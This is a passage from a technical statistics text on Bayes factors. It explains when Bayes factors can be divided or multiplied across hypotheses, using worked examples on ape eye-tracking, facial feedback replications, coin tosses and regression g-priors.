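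Mayo also argues that both hypotheses in a Bayes factor may be poor. Van Dongen and colleagues had written that if the alternative is that all swans are black, one white swan is enough for a stringent test of the claim that 90 per cent of swans are white. That swan refutes the alternative, so the Bayes factor is infinite. Mayo answers that one white swan is hardly evidence that 90 per cent of swans are white. If three of ten observed swans are white, the Bayes factor for the 90 per cent claim against "all black" is still infinite, but the data favour the claim that 30 per cent are white over the 90 per cent claim by about 30,000 to 1.

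She calls it a fallacy to treat data as good evidence for a hypothesis because they are much less probable under one rival, when the hypothesis and its rival do not cover all the possibilities. Her own tests always set a claim against its denial. The ape example meets this standard, since H0 and H1 together cover every value of θ. The swan example can meet it too, if the alternative to the 90 per cent claim makes all percentages of white swans equally likely. One white swan then favours the claim by only 1.8 to 1.

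Even when the rival covers everything, the winner may still predict badly. Tendeiro, Kiers and Monden (2025), in *Null hypothesis testing, estimation, and prediction*, examined the Bayes factor that popular software uses by default to compare two groups. It can favour the alternative hypothesis even when that hypothesis generates much more unreasonable data than the null hypothesis does. Users therefore need to check the winning model's predictions as well as the Bayes factor.

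The two sides also interpret a famous test of Einstein's theory of gravity differently. Van Dongen and colleagues treat the eclipse observations of 1919 as a model experiment because Einstein and Newton made sharply different predictions about how far the sun bends starlight. Mayo describes a longer process, in which astronomers first had to show that the bending exceeded Newton's value of 0.87 seconds of arc, and then to rule out, one by one, other explanations that would have saved Newton's theory. Some of these explanations fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Precise estimates of the bending came only with radio observations of quasars in the 1960s.

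### Before and after the data

Van Dongen and colleagues concede that a Bayes factor is the same whether or not the test was severe. Yet they write that we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is large enough and the probability of misleading evidence was low. Mayo points out that they cannot hold both positions. If the Bayes factor contains all the evidence in the data, the second condition cannot be necessary once we have the data.

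She is right about the inconsistency, and the simplest repair is to make the second condition a rule for planning. Before experiment 2, the design analysis gave a 15 per cent chance of misleading evidence for H0, which was a good reason to test more apes. Once we know that the count was 17, the fact that it could have been 11 does not change how probable 17 was under each hypothesis. The expected log Bayes factor and the stopping rule also belong to planning, provided that the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance.

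Searching is different, because it affects the evidence in hand. A hypothesis that researchers took from the data did not predict them, and a Bayes factor for the best of 20 results leaves out 19 results that bear on the question. The choice of rival hypothesis also matters after the data are in, because it determines what the Bayes factor means. A BF10 of 6.92 means that H1 predicted the looks better than H0 did, but H1 could still be a poor account of how apes look.

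Mayo proposes that researchers report severity alongside the Bayes factor, and in *My BJPS paper*, a blog post announcing the article, she invited suggestions on how to do it. For experiment 2, they would report a severity of 0.99 for the claim that θ is above 0.5, along with a BF10 of 6.92. But severity must be calculated from the method the researchers actually used. If they had tried 20 habits and reported one, the 0.99 would also be wrong, and readers could discover this only from a full record of what the researchers tried.

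## Comparing an informed hypothesis with a default one through the null

Statistical software usually compares each alternative with the null hypothesis. A researcher who tests both Hr and H1 on experiment 2 therefore gets BFr0 and BF10, but no direct comparison of Hr and H1. That comparison, BFr1, equals BFr0 divided by BF10. It measures how much better the apes' looks can be predicted from the results of experiment 1 than from a prior distribution that ignores those results.

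### Cancelling the null

Each Bayes factor is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods, so

BFr0 / BF10 = [P(d | Hr) / P(d | H0)] / [P(d | H1) / P(d | H0)]

= P(d | Hr) / P(d | H1) = BFr1

Dividing BFr0 by BF10 gives BFr1, because the probability of the data under H0 appears in both Bayes factors and cancels. Statisticians call this property *transitivity*. Because BF01 is the reciprocal of BF10, we can also write BFr1 = BFr0 × BF01. Morey (2026) gives the rule as (A/C)/(B/C) = A/B in *Using the 'BayesFactor' package, version 0.9.2+*, the manual for the R package. The package returns an error if a user tries to put Bayes factors with different denominators in one list.

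H0 does not have to be true, or even plausible, for this comparison to work. Suppose we replace it with the absurd hypothesis that only 1 ape in 100 looks at the target, θ = 0.01. After 17 looks in 22, the Bayes factors for Hr and H1 against this hypothesis are both above 10^28. Their ratio is 2.4, the same as when we go through H0.

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

log BFr1 = log BFr0 − log BF10

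On the log scale, the Bayes factor between two hypotheses is the difference between their Bayes factors against the null, so the null serves only as a reference point. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) calls evidence positive when the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor passes 1, strong when it passes 3 and very strong when it passes 5, which roughly matches Kass and Raftery's scale. These grades cannot be subtracted in the same way, since two hypotheses can both have positive evidence against the null while the evidence between them is too weak for any label.

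### Experiment 1 as a forecast of experiment 2

To score Hr, we average the likelihood over its Beta(21, 11) prior. The weight of each θ is θ^20 (1−θ)^10 divided by a constant, B(21, 11), that makes the weights add up to 1. For whole numbers, B(a, b) = (a−1)! (b−1)! / (a+b−1)!. Multiplying the weight by the likelihood, C(22,17) θ^17 (1−θ)^5, adds the exponents, and the integral over θ gives

P(17 of 22 | Hr) = C(22,17) × B(38, 16) / B(21, 11) = 0.103

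The 38 is 21 + 17 and the 16 is 11 + 5. Repeating the calculation for every count from 0 to 22 gives a *beta-binomial* distribution, which is the forecast that someone who had seen only experiment 1 would make for experiment 2.

Under H0, the count of 17 has a probability of 0.00628, so BFr0 is 16.4, the value that Ly and colleagues report. Dividing this by the BF10 of 6.92 gives a BFr1 of 2.4. The same calculation in natural logarithms is 2.800 − 1.935 = 0.865. There is positive evidence for both alternatives over H0, but the evidence for Hr over H1 is worth no more than a bare mention.

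The table shows how the comparison would have turned out for other counts.

| Looks at the target, out of 22 | Probability under Hr | BFr0 | BF10 | BFr1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0026 | 1/6.7 | 2.4 | 1/16 |
| 11 | 0.0646 | 1/2.6 | 1/3.9 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.1366 | 3.4 | 1.07 | 3.1 |
| 17 | 0.1033 | 16.4 | 6.92 | 2.4 |
| 22 | 0.0011 | 4,660 | 182,000 | 1/39 |

Hr makes a riskier prediction than H1. It predicts the data better than H1 only if the count is between 11 and 18, which is 8 of the 23 possible counts, and the observed count was 17. The hypothesis that θ is exactly 2/3 beats H1 on the same eight counts, but Hr spreads its prior around 2/3, so it loses by less when the count is low. Six looks would have favored H1 over θ = 2/3 by a factor of 286, but over Hr by a factor of only 16. At 17 looks, spreading the prior makes little difference, because the data favor θ = 2/3 over H1 by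 a factor of 2.5 and Hr over H1 by a factor of 2.4.

The row for 11 looks shows why one should divide the two Bayes factors even when both alternatives predict the data worse than the null. An even split would have favoured H0 over both, but less strongly over Hr, because Hr puts more of its weight near 0.5 than the other alternative does.

A BFr1 of 2.4 is weak support for the idea that experiment 1 was a good guide to experiment 2. Almost all the apes in experiment 2 had already taken part in experiment 1, so the success of Hr is evidence that much the same animals behaved similarly when shown a second film. It is weaker evidence that the forecast would do well for other apes.

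### Adding a direction

The same identity turns a two-sided test into a one-sided one. H+ has a Bayes factor of 1.99 against H1, its share of the posterior distribution divided by its share of the prior, so

BF+0 = BF+1 × BF10 = 1.99 × 6.92 = 13.8

A researcher who has run the two-sided test needs only the share of the posterior distribution on the predicted side to get the one-sided result. Morey's manual gives an example that compares ten people's sleep under two conditions. The Bayes factor over the null is 17.3 for a difference in either direction, 34.4 for a difference in one direction, and 0.101 for a difference in the other. Dividing 34.4 by 0.101 gives a Bayes factor of 341 for the first direction over the second, although neither calculation compared the two directions with each other.

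We can now see where the lead of Hr over H1 comes from. Against H+, the Bayes factor for Hr is 16.4/13.8, or 1.19, and

BFr1 = BFr+ × BF+1 = 1.19 × 1.99 = 2.4

On the logarithmic scale, this is 0.177 + 0.688 = 0.865. Someone who ignored the numbers from experiment 1 and predicted only that apes favour the target would have had four fifths of Hr's advantage over H1. Comparing Hr only with H1 would credit experiment 1 with a prediction that the researchers could have made from their theory alone.

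### An expert's prediction that failed

The informed hypothesis can also come from an expert. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, our facial expression can affect how we feel, even if no feeling caused the expression. In 1988, three psychologists reported that people who held a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it with their lips, which produces something like a pout. Seventeen laboratories later repeated the experiment using a common plan. On average, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. Default one-sided tests favoured the null hypothesis in all 17 laboratories, in 13 of them by a factor of more than 3.

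These tests used a default prior distribution, so a more realistic prediction might have done better. Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers (2017), in *Informed Bayesian T-Tests*, therefore asked an expert, the social psychologist Suzanne Oosterwijk, how large she would expect the effect to be. They measured the effect as δ (delta), the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

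They asked her to suppose that the effect exists. Otherwise her answers would have mixed the size of the effect with her doubts about whether it exists, which belong in the prior odds. She first agreed with them that the theory predicts a direction, so the test should be one-sided. She then gave 0.35 as the median for δ, and 0.25 and 0.45 as the values that cut off roughly the lowest and highest thirds of the distribution. They refined the shape with a web application for drawing such distributions and with plots that helped her choose how heavy the tails should be. After about an hour they had a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, centred on 0.35 with a scale of 0.102 and 3 degrees of freedom.

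This curve is narrower than her first answers implied. The middle third of its weight lies between about 0.30 and 0.40, so the final hypothesis was more specific than the one she started with.

The data came from Oosterwijk's own laboratory in Amsterdam. The 53 people in the "smile" group gave an average rating of 4.63, and the 57 in the "pout" group gave 4.87. The difference was opposite to the predicted direction, with t(108) = −0.90 and an effect of −0.17. Gronau and colleagues compared the null hypothesis with both the expert's hypothesis and the usual default in psychology, a very heavy-tailed curve centred on zero with a scale of 0.707, and restricted both alternatives to positive effects. The null hypothesis predicted the data 11.5 times as well as the expert's hypothesis and 8.7 times as well as the default.

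Dividing the two Bayes factors gives 11.5/8.7 = 1.3 in favour of the default. The expert's hypothesis did worse against the null because it put nearly all its weight on effects well above zero. The difference is small because the default also predicted the data poorly, with half its weight on effects above 0.707, which are even further from the data than the expert's 0.35.

We can score two other hypotheses with the same t-value to show how much the shape of the prediction matters. The first is that δ is exactly 0.35. The second follows a method in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice* (Dienes, 2016), which represents a theory that predicts a positive effect by the upper half of a normal curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation is the effect size that the theory leads one to expect, here 0.35. The curve gives the most weight to small effects and about a third of its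 weight to effects larger than 0.35.

| One-sided hypothesis about δ | Bayes factor for the null hypothesis against it |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.35 | about 28 |
| Expert's curve, centred on 0.35 | 11.5 |
| Default curve, centred on 0 | 8.7 |
| Half-normal curve, standard deviation 0.35 | about 3.6 |

Dividing one row's Bayes factor by another's compares the two hypotheses. The half-normal curve predicted the data about 3.2 times as well as the expert's curve, although both take 0.35 as the typical size of the effect. The result therefore counts more against a precise version of the expert's prediction than against a cautious one. A reader who saw only the 11.5 could not see this difference.

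Oosterwijk already knew how the replication had turned out. Gronau and colleagues asked her to ignore the result, which is hard to do. If it had influenced her answers, it would probably have moved her median towards zero, which would have helped her hypothesis on these data.

The two priors also give different estimates of the effect. Without the restriction to positive values, the posterior median is 0.153 under the expert's prior and −0.152 under the default. The sample of 110 people was too small to outweigh the expert's prior, and a Bayes factor of 1.3 gives little reason to trust one estimate over the other.

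### When beating the null means little

A Bayes factor against the null can be large because the alternative predicted well or because the null predicted badly. Morey's manual illustrates the second case with measurements of guinea pigs' teeth after different doses of vitamin C from two sources. Dose has such a large effect that a model without it predicts the data very badly. Against a model with no effects, the Bayes factor is 2.9 × 10^14 for a model in which dose and source each have an effect, and 7.4 × 10^14 for a model in which the effect of the source also depends on the dose. The evidence favors the second of these models over the first by only about 2.7 to 1. Morey gets this figure from a longer calculation, because the software estimates such Bayes factors by random sampling and dividing one estimate by another combines their errors.

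Comparing two hypotheses through the null is more misleading when a threshold is applied. *Informed Bayesian survival analysis* (2021) compares two hypotheses about a treatment, that 60 per cent or 70 per cent of patients recover, with the same null hypothesis. The Bayes factors are 2.75 and 5.31. A researcher who requires a Bayes factor of 5 would accept the second hypothesis but not the first, though the data favour the second over the first by only 1.9 to 1.

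Ly and colleagues imagine that, after experiment 1, researchers test 50 apes and only 5 look first at the target. The original finding would clearly have failed to replicate, but the Bayes factor for Hr against H0 is 35.6. Ly and colleagues call this the *replication paradox*.

The marginal likelihood of H0, which is the probability it gives to 5 looks in 50, is about 2 in a billion, and that of Hr is about 7 in 100 million. Both hypotheses predicted the result very badly, but H0 did worse. Before the replication, Hr put 3.5 per cent of its weight on values of θ below 0.5, because 20 looks in 30 do not rule out that apes slightly prefer the distractor. These values contradict the original finding, but they supply 99.96 per cent of Hr's marginal likelihood and are the reason it beats H0.

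H1 gives 5 of 50 a probability of 1/51, so BF10 is about 10 million. Dividing this by BFr0, which is 35.6, shows that H1 predicted the data about 290,000 times as well as Hr did. A researcher who reported only BFr0 would announce a successful replication and miss that the knowledge from experiment 1 had made the forecast far worse. Reporting BF10 as well would reveal this.

The paradox needs a fairly large replication. It could not occur with 22 apes, because even if none had looked at the target, H0 would have predicted the result 1.7 times as well as Hr. With 50 apes, Hr predicts the result better than H0 whenever 10 or fewer look at the target. As the sample grows, any fixed proportion below one half becomes almost impossible under θ = 0.5, so a hypothesis that gives even a little weight to values of θ near that proportion will predict it better.

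*The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) also attributes the paradox to the relative nature of Bayes factors. It describes an alternative to the replication Bayes factor that replaces the exact null with a sceptical prior distribution around zero. That distribution predicts results in the wrong direction less badly than a single point does, so the paradox is rarer but still possible. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) warns researchers choosing a sample size to count only results in the original direction when they calculate the chance that the replication Bayes factor will signal success. Otherwise, they will plan partly for results that contradict the original finding.

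Ly and colleagues trace the surprise to an assumption that the formula leaves out, namely that the proponent's hypothesis has a direction. Krupenye and colleagues clearly expected apes to favour the target. If we remove the weight that Hr gives to values of θ below 0.5, the identity for one-sided tests applies again. The share of the distribution above 0.5 was 0.965 before the replication and is 0.000376 after it, so the Bayes factor for the restricted hypothesis against H0 is

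35.6 × 0.000376 / 0.965 = 1/72

The restricted version turns 35.6 in favour of the proponent into 72 in favour of the null.

This answers the question about replication, but the factor of 72 is not evidence that apes look at random. H1 still predicts the data 10 million times as well as H0, and a hypothesis that apes favour the distractor would do about twice as well as H1. Ly and colleagues recommend one-sided tests in general, but warn that such tests can keep researchers from seeing an effect in the opposite direction. If the data suggest a reversed effect, they propose treating it as a new hypothesis and testing it in a further experiment.

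### Forecasts for 350,757 coin flips

A theory can also supply the informed hypothesis. In 2007 the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out the physics of a hand-tossed coin. The coin wobbles, so it spends slightly more time in the air with its original upper side facing up. They used video recordings of real tosses to predict that a coin would land on the side it started on about 51 per cent of the time.

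Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people, nearly all co-authors of the study, filmed themselves tossing 44 kinds of coin. In 178,079 of 350,757 tosses, the coin landed on the side it started on, a proportion of 0.5077.

Let θ now be the probability that a coin lands on its starting side, and assume for now that it is the same for every toss. The table compares four hypotheses. The first three are a fair coin, a default that makes all values of θ equally likely, and the forecast of 51 per cent taken as exact. The fourth is the informed hypothesis that Bartoš and colleagues used in their first analysis. It gives θ a Beta(5100, 4900) distribution, centred at 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and allows only values above 0.5.

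| Hypothesis | Probability of exactly 178,079 | Bayes factor against θ = 0.5 | Bayes factor against the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 1.2 × 10^−21 | 1 | 4 × 10^−16 |
| Default, all values equally likely | 1 in 350,758 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1 |
| θ = 0.51 | 1 in 30,000 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 11.5 |
| Informed, Beta(5100, 4900) above 0.5 | 1 in 4,800 | 1.76 × 10^17 | 72 |

In the third column, all three alternatives look overwhelmingly better than the null, and the differences between them are hard to see. Dividing each entry by 2.4 × 10^15 gives the last column, which shows how much the physics improved the predictions. The forecast of exactly 51 per cent predicted the data 11.5 times as well as a hypothesis with no physics in it, and the forecast that allowed for some error predicted them 72 times as well.

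The exact forecast of θ = 0.51 was slightly wrong. The observed proportion is 2.7 standard errors lower, and a significance test would reject the forecast with a p-value of about 0.006. The forecast still predicted the data much better than the default, which spread its weight over values no one would expect of a coin, such as 0.2 and 0.9. The informed hypothesis did about six times as well as the exact forecast because it treated 51 per cent as approximate, as the three mathematicians had.

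The preprint *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) shows how much the Bayes factor depends on the particular curve by computing it for a family of informed priors with different peaks. The best of them, which peaks at 0.5062, has a Bayes factor of 2.85 × 10^17 against θ = 0.5. That is only 1.6 times the figure for the original curve, and choosing that peak required knowing the results.

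The researchers also tested whether coins favour heads, though no theory suggests that they do. Of the 350,757 tosses, 175,421 came up heads, almost exactly half. Bartoš and colleagues used a narrow prior distribution around 0.5, reasoning that any bias would have to be tiny, and the null hypothesis predicted the data about 6 times as well as this alternative. The null predicted the data 468 times as well as the default, which treats all values as equally likely. The narrow alternative therefore predicted the data about 79 times as well as the default. A researcher who had used only the default would have reported far stronger evidence for fair coins, mostly because the default predicted the data so poorly.

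All these numbers depend on the assumption that every toss has the same θ, which the data contradict. Among the 48 people, the proportion of same-side landings ranged from 0.487 to 0.601. If people differ, we learn a lot about one person from 15,000 of their tosses, but much less about people in general. The simple analysis treats those tosses as 15,000 independent pieces of evidence about everyone.

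Bartoš and colleagues therefore prefer a model in which each person has their own probability and each coin its own tendency towards heads. They combined 16 versions of it, with and without each kind of bias and variation, and weighted each version by how well it predicted the data. The Bayes factor for a same-side bias fell from 1.76 × 10^17 to 2,359.

The smaller Bayes factor, from the fuller model, is also more stable. When the researchers left out the four people with the most extreme results, who had made about 3 per cent of the tosses, it dropped only from 2,359 to 787. The simple Bayes factor dropped by a factor of more than a billion, to 1.28 × 10^8. Neither analysis can rule out that some people influenced their own tosses, since they all knew the hypothesis under test.

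The Bayes factor of 2,359 doesn't belong in the table because its null hypothesis lets people differ from one another, while the null in the table gives everyone the same θ of 0.5. The two nulls give the data different probabilities, so they do not cancel when 2,359 is divided by 2.4 × 10^15, and the resulting ratio of a trillion to one for the default over the mathematicians' forecast is not valid. Comparing the forecast with a default in the fuller model would require putting a uniform prior on the average same-side probability in that model and computing a new Bayes factor against that model's null.

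## When Bayes factors multiply across hypotheses and when they do not

Dividing BFr0 by BF10 gave the right comparison of Hr with H1 because H0 assigned the 17 looks the same probability, 0.00628, in both Bayes factors. Transitivity requires only that the shared hypothesis has the same marginal likelihood in both ratios. The two analyses of the coin flips failed this requirement because each used a different version of "no bias".

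Papers seldom print marginal likelihoods, so readers usually have to judge from the description of a study whether the requirement holds. Four conditions ensure that it does:

1. Both Bayes factors use the same data, with the same exclusions and the same constants kept or dropped.
2. The shared hypothesis has the same prior distribution on its nuisance parameters in both.
3. Each hypothesis keeps one prior distribution, whatever its rival.
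4. Any *improper* prior, one whose weights do not add up to a finite total, applies only to parameters that the hypotheses share.

### The same data and the same constants

Suppose one team computes a BFr0 of 16.4 from all 22 looks, while another excludes one ape that looked at the target, because of a fault in the eye tracker. The second team has 16 of 21 looks at the target and a BF10 of 4.7. Dividing 16.4 by 4.7 gives a BFr1 of 3.5 instead of 2.4. Neither team has made a mistake, but the probability of the data under H0 does not cancel in the division, because it is 0.0063 for 17 of 22 looks and 0.0097 for 16 of 21.

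A Bayes factor can be wrong when its marginal likelihoods come from different programs, because the programs may not keep the same constants. The probability of 17 looks in 22 includes the factor C(22,17) = 26,334. A program can omit this factor because it cancels when both marginal likelihoods include it. But if one program keeps it for H1 and another drops it for H0, BF10 is 4,194,304/23, or about 182,000, instead of 6.92.

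### A null with an open parameter

In the ape example, H0 fixes the only parameter, so two researchers who both test θ = 0.5 must be testing the same hypothesis. But many null hypotheses leave a parameter unspecified. Suppose we ask whether apes look at the target equally often in experiments 1 and 2, ignoring that nearly the same apes took part in both. The null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal, but it does not specify the common rate. That rate is a nuisance parameter and needs a prior distribution.

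Team A treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, both for the common rate under the null and for the two separate rates under the alternative. Team B does the same but allows only rates above 0.5.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of both counts if the rates are equal | 0.00333 | 0.00666 |
| Probability of both counts if the rates are separate | 0.00140 | 0.00538 |
| Bayes factor for separate rates against equal rates | 0.42 | 0.81 |

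Team B's alternative predicted the counts 3.8 times as well as team A's (0.00538/0.00140). Dividing the Bayes factors, 0.81/0.42, gives only 1.9 because team B's null also predicted the counts twice as well as team A's. The nulls differ in this way even though both teams would describe theirs as "no difference between the experiments".

### One name for two alternatives

The third condition fails most easily when two papers both use the term "the alternative hypothesis". Suppose one paper finds that Hr beats the alternative by 2.4 to 1, and another finds that the alternative beats the null by 13.8 to 1. Multiplying these Bayes factors gives 32.7 for Hr against H0, but the true value is 16.4.

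The first paper's alternative was H1 and the second's was H+. The product is therefore too large by a factor of 1.99, the Bayes factor for H+ against H1. A correct chain needs the same alternative in both steps, either 2.4 × 6.92 through H1 or 1.19 × 13.8 through H+, and both give about 16.4. A reader can miss this error because both papers used the same data, null and flat curve, and differed only in whether the test was one-sided.

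### Against all the others

A Bayes factor can also compare one hypothesis with all the others in a set taken together. The statistics program JASP prints a column of these factors when it compares several models. If H0, H1 and Hr have equal prior probabilities, Hr is compared with an even mixture of H0 and H1, whose Bayes factor against H0 is (1 + 6.92)/2 = 3.96. The factor for Hr against the others is 16.4/3.96 = 4.15. H1 is compared with an even mixture of H0 and Hr, which gives a factor of 6.92/8.72 = 0.79.

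| | Bayes factor against H0 | Bayes factor against the other two | Posterior probability | Posterior divided by prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hr | 16.4 | 4.15 | 0.675 | 2.02 |
| H1 | 6.92 | 0.79 | 0.284 | 0.85 |
| H0 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Hr's entry divided by H1's | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Dividing the entries in the second column gives 5.2 instead of 2.4. This overstates the evidence for Hr over H1 because Hr is compared with an alternative that includes the weaker H0 and H1, while H1 is compared with one that includes the stronger Hr. H1's factor is also below 1, which makes it appear to have lost support, although it predicted the data almost seven times as well as the null did.

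A reader who knows the prior probabilities can recover the Bayes factor for Hr against H1. The prior odds of Hr against the other two hypotheses were 1 to 2, so a Bayes factor of 4.15 makes the posterior odds 2.08 and the posterior probability 0.675. The same steps give 0.284 for H1. Since Hr and H1 were equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor between them is the ratio of these probabilities, 2.4.

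Adding a hypothesis also changes these factors. If H+ is added with the same prior probability as each of the other three, the factor for Hr against all the others falls from 4.15 to 2.3, even though the data and Hr are unchanged. The factor for Hr against H1 is still 2.4. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, point out that the Bayes factor between two fixed models does not depend on how many other candidate variables a researcher considers. They see this as a reason to use the prior probabilities of models to correct for searching, since the Bayes factor does not include that correction.

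The last column of the table holds *relative belief ratios*, which divide the posterior probability of a hypothesis by its prior probability. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, prefer this ratio to the Bayes factor and consider it simpler and more basic. They define a Bayes factor as a comparison of a hypothesis with its complement, which is the table's comparison with "all the others". Both measures are above 1 exactly when the data have raised the probability of the hypothesis.

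Dividing two relative belief ratios from the same analysis gives the Bayes factor between their hypotheses. Each ratio is a hypothesis's marginal likelihood divided by the overall probability of the data. That probability is the same for every hypothesis in the set, so it cancels, just as the marginal likelihood of H0 cancels between two Bayes factors against H0. But it depends on the prior probabilities and on which hypotheses are in the set, so it generally does not cancel between ratios from different analyses.

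In *Misconception*, a Bayesian Spectacles post about relative belief ratios, Wagenmakers and Gronau show that the Bayes factor and the relative belief ratio can rank evidence differently. In their example, a Bayes factor of 4 for a model with a prior probability of 0.9 corresponds to a relative belief ratio of 1.08, while a Bayes factor of 2 for a model with a prior probability of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of 1.82. The first model's probability could rise only slightly because it was already high.

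### Improper priors and their arbitrary constants

Researchers who know little about a parameter often want to give all its values equal weight. If the parameter can be any real number, this flat prior has infinite total weight, and no constant can scale it to add up to 1. This seldom matters for estimating the parameter, because Bayes' rule divides the constant out of the posterior distribution, but the constant remains in the marginal likelihood.

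Suppose 100 measurements have a known standard deviation of 1 centimetre and an average of 0.3 centimetres, which is three standard errors from zero. One hypothesis fixes the true mean at zero and the other gives every mean the same weight c per centimetre. The Bayes factor for the second is

c × √(2π/100) × e^4.5 = 22.6 × c

With a weight of 1 per centimetre, the Bayes factor is 22.6. A weight of 1 per millimetre, which is 10 per centimetre, gives 226. A weight of 1 per metre gives 0.226, or 4.4 to 1 in favour of a mean of zero. All three priors are flat, so flatness alone does not determine which one to use.

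Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, consider the first of these answers reasonable for this kind of problem. They warn more sharply against replacing the improper prior with an arbitrarily wide proper one. In this example, a normal prior for the mean with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives 11 to 1 in favour of zero, and a standard deviation of 10 metres gives 111 to 1.

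The constant c cancels from the Bayes factor when the parameter appears in both hypotheses with the same improper prior, because c then multiplies both marginal likelihoods. The default *t*-test in the facial feedback example depends on this. The spread of the ratings has the same improper prior under the null and the alternative. The effect size appears only in the alternative, so its prior must be proper.

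*On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) adds that the shared parameter must mean the same thing in both models. Berger and Pericchi show how easily this fails with two models of a car's fuel consumption, one using only weight and the other using weight and engine size. Heavy cars tend to have large engines, so the weight coefficient in the first model also includes some of the effect of engine size. An expert might expect the weight coefficient to be about 0.8 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

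The two models may therefore have different priors for "the same" coefficient. The Bayes factors remain transitive as long as the weight-only model has the same prior, centred on 0.8, in every comparison.

### Regression models compared through the null or the full model

Ten possible predictors give 1,024 regression models, and most pairs of these models are not nested (neither is a special case of the other). Researchers usually compare every model with one base model, then divide the Bayes factors of any two models to compare them with each other. According to *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025), the customary base is the model with only an intercept, which predicts the same value for every case.

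Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008), in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, call the choice of base model "completely arbitrary" in principle, as long as the prior for each model does not depend on the comparison. Whether the priors meet this condition depends on how the researcher constructs them. The popular *g-prior* gives a model's coefficients a normal distribution centred on zero, with a width set by a number g, and gives improper priors to the parameters that both models share.

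In the *null-based* version, the common parameters are always the intercept and the spread of the errors, and each model has a g-prior on all its other coefficients. For n observations and a model with k predictors that explains a share R² of the variance, the Bayes factor against the null model is

(1 + g)^((n−k−1)/2) / [1 + g(1 − R²)]^((n−1)/2)

Each model has one prior here, so these factors can be divided.

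In the *full-based* version, the base is the model with all m predictors. The parameters it shares with a smaller model get improper priors, and only the extra coefficients get a g-prior. With W for the unexplained share of the variance in the full model divided by that in the smaller one, the Bayes factor for the full model is

(1 + g)^((n−m−1)/2) / [1 + gW]^((n−k−1)/2)

The prior of the full model now depends on which model it is compared with. Against the weight-only model, the full model of fuel consumption has a flat prior on the coefficient of weight and a g-prior on that of engine size. Against the engine-only model, the coefficient of engine size has the flat prior and that of weight has the g-prior. Liang and colleagues call this an incoherent prior specification for the full model.

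The size of the discrepancy depends on the data. Suppose that, with 20 cars and g = 20, weight alone explains 95 per cent of the variance in fuel consumption, engine size alone explains 90 per cent, and the two together explain 96 per cent.

| | Null-based priors | Full-based priors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only, against the full model | 1.68 | 0.684 |
| Engine size only, against the full model | 0.0358 | 0.00224 |
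| Weight only, against engine size only | 47 | 306 |

Both columns compare the models through the full model, but only the 47 is an ordinary Bayes factor between two models with fixed priors. The 306 comes from cancelling two different full models that share a name. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether adding engine size to weight improves the predictions. With R² values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.55, 30 cars and g = 30, the last row would be 12.1 and 11.6, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

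Scott and Berger report that defenders of the full-based approach see the full model as usually the more sensible yardstick, because scientists rarely believe that no predictor matters. They also note that one can define each model's marginal likelihood as its Bayes factor against a chosen base. The resulting numbers are consistent with one another because they share a denominator, but a different base gives a different set of numbers.

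Maruyama and Strawderman (2010), in *Robust Bayesian variable selection with sub-harmonic priors*, keep the full model as the base and change the priors instead. They call a collection of Bayes factors *coherent* if BF12 = BF10 × BF02 and BF12 = 1/BF21 for all its members. Each model's prior depends only on that model, so the full model has the same prior in every comparison. The prior on g is improper, but it is the same in every model with at least one predictor, so its constant cancels when those models are compared.

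The intercept-only model has no g, so the constant would not cancel in a comparison with it. Maruyama and Strawderman first gave this model a prior probability of zero, and some reviewers objected on philosophical grounds. A modified version includes the model by in effect counting the intercept as one more coefficient, and it is coherent for all the models.

### Training the prior on part of the data

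Another way to remove the arbitrary constant is to update the improper prior with a *minimal training sample*, the smallest part of the data that makes the posterior proper, and then use that posterior as the prior for the rest of the data. The constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. Berger and Pericchi named the resulting Bayes factor the *intrinsic Bayes factor*.

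In the ape data, a training sample of two looks turns an improper prior into the flat prior of H1. The improper prior weights θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1−θ)), and updating it on one look at the target and one at the distractor gives Beta(1, 1). The remaining data are 16 looks at the target in 20, and the Bayes factor for H1 against θ = 0.5 is 10.3. The 17 looks at the target and 5 at the distractor form 85 possible training pairs, and each pair gives the same Bayes factor.

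Dividing the BFr0 of 16.4 by this 10.3 would be wrong. The intrinsic Bayes factor uses 20 looks to evaluate H0 and BFr0 uses 22, so the first condition fails even though both teams had the same apes.

When the data are measurements rather than counts, different training samples give different Bayes factors, and researchers usually average them. Averaged Bayes factors do not multiply across hypotheses, even within one paper. Suppose there are two training samples and three hypotheses, A, B and C.

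| | First training sample | Second training sample | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B against C | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| A against C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The factors multiply correctly within each training sample, but their arithmetic means do not, since 2.5 × 2.5 is 6.25 and not 4. The mean for B against A is also 0.625 rather than 1/2.5, or 0.4. Geometric means avoid both problems, because the geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means.

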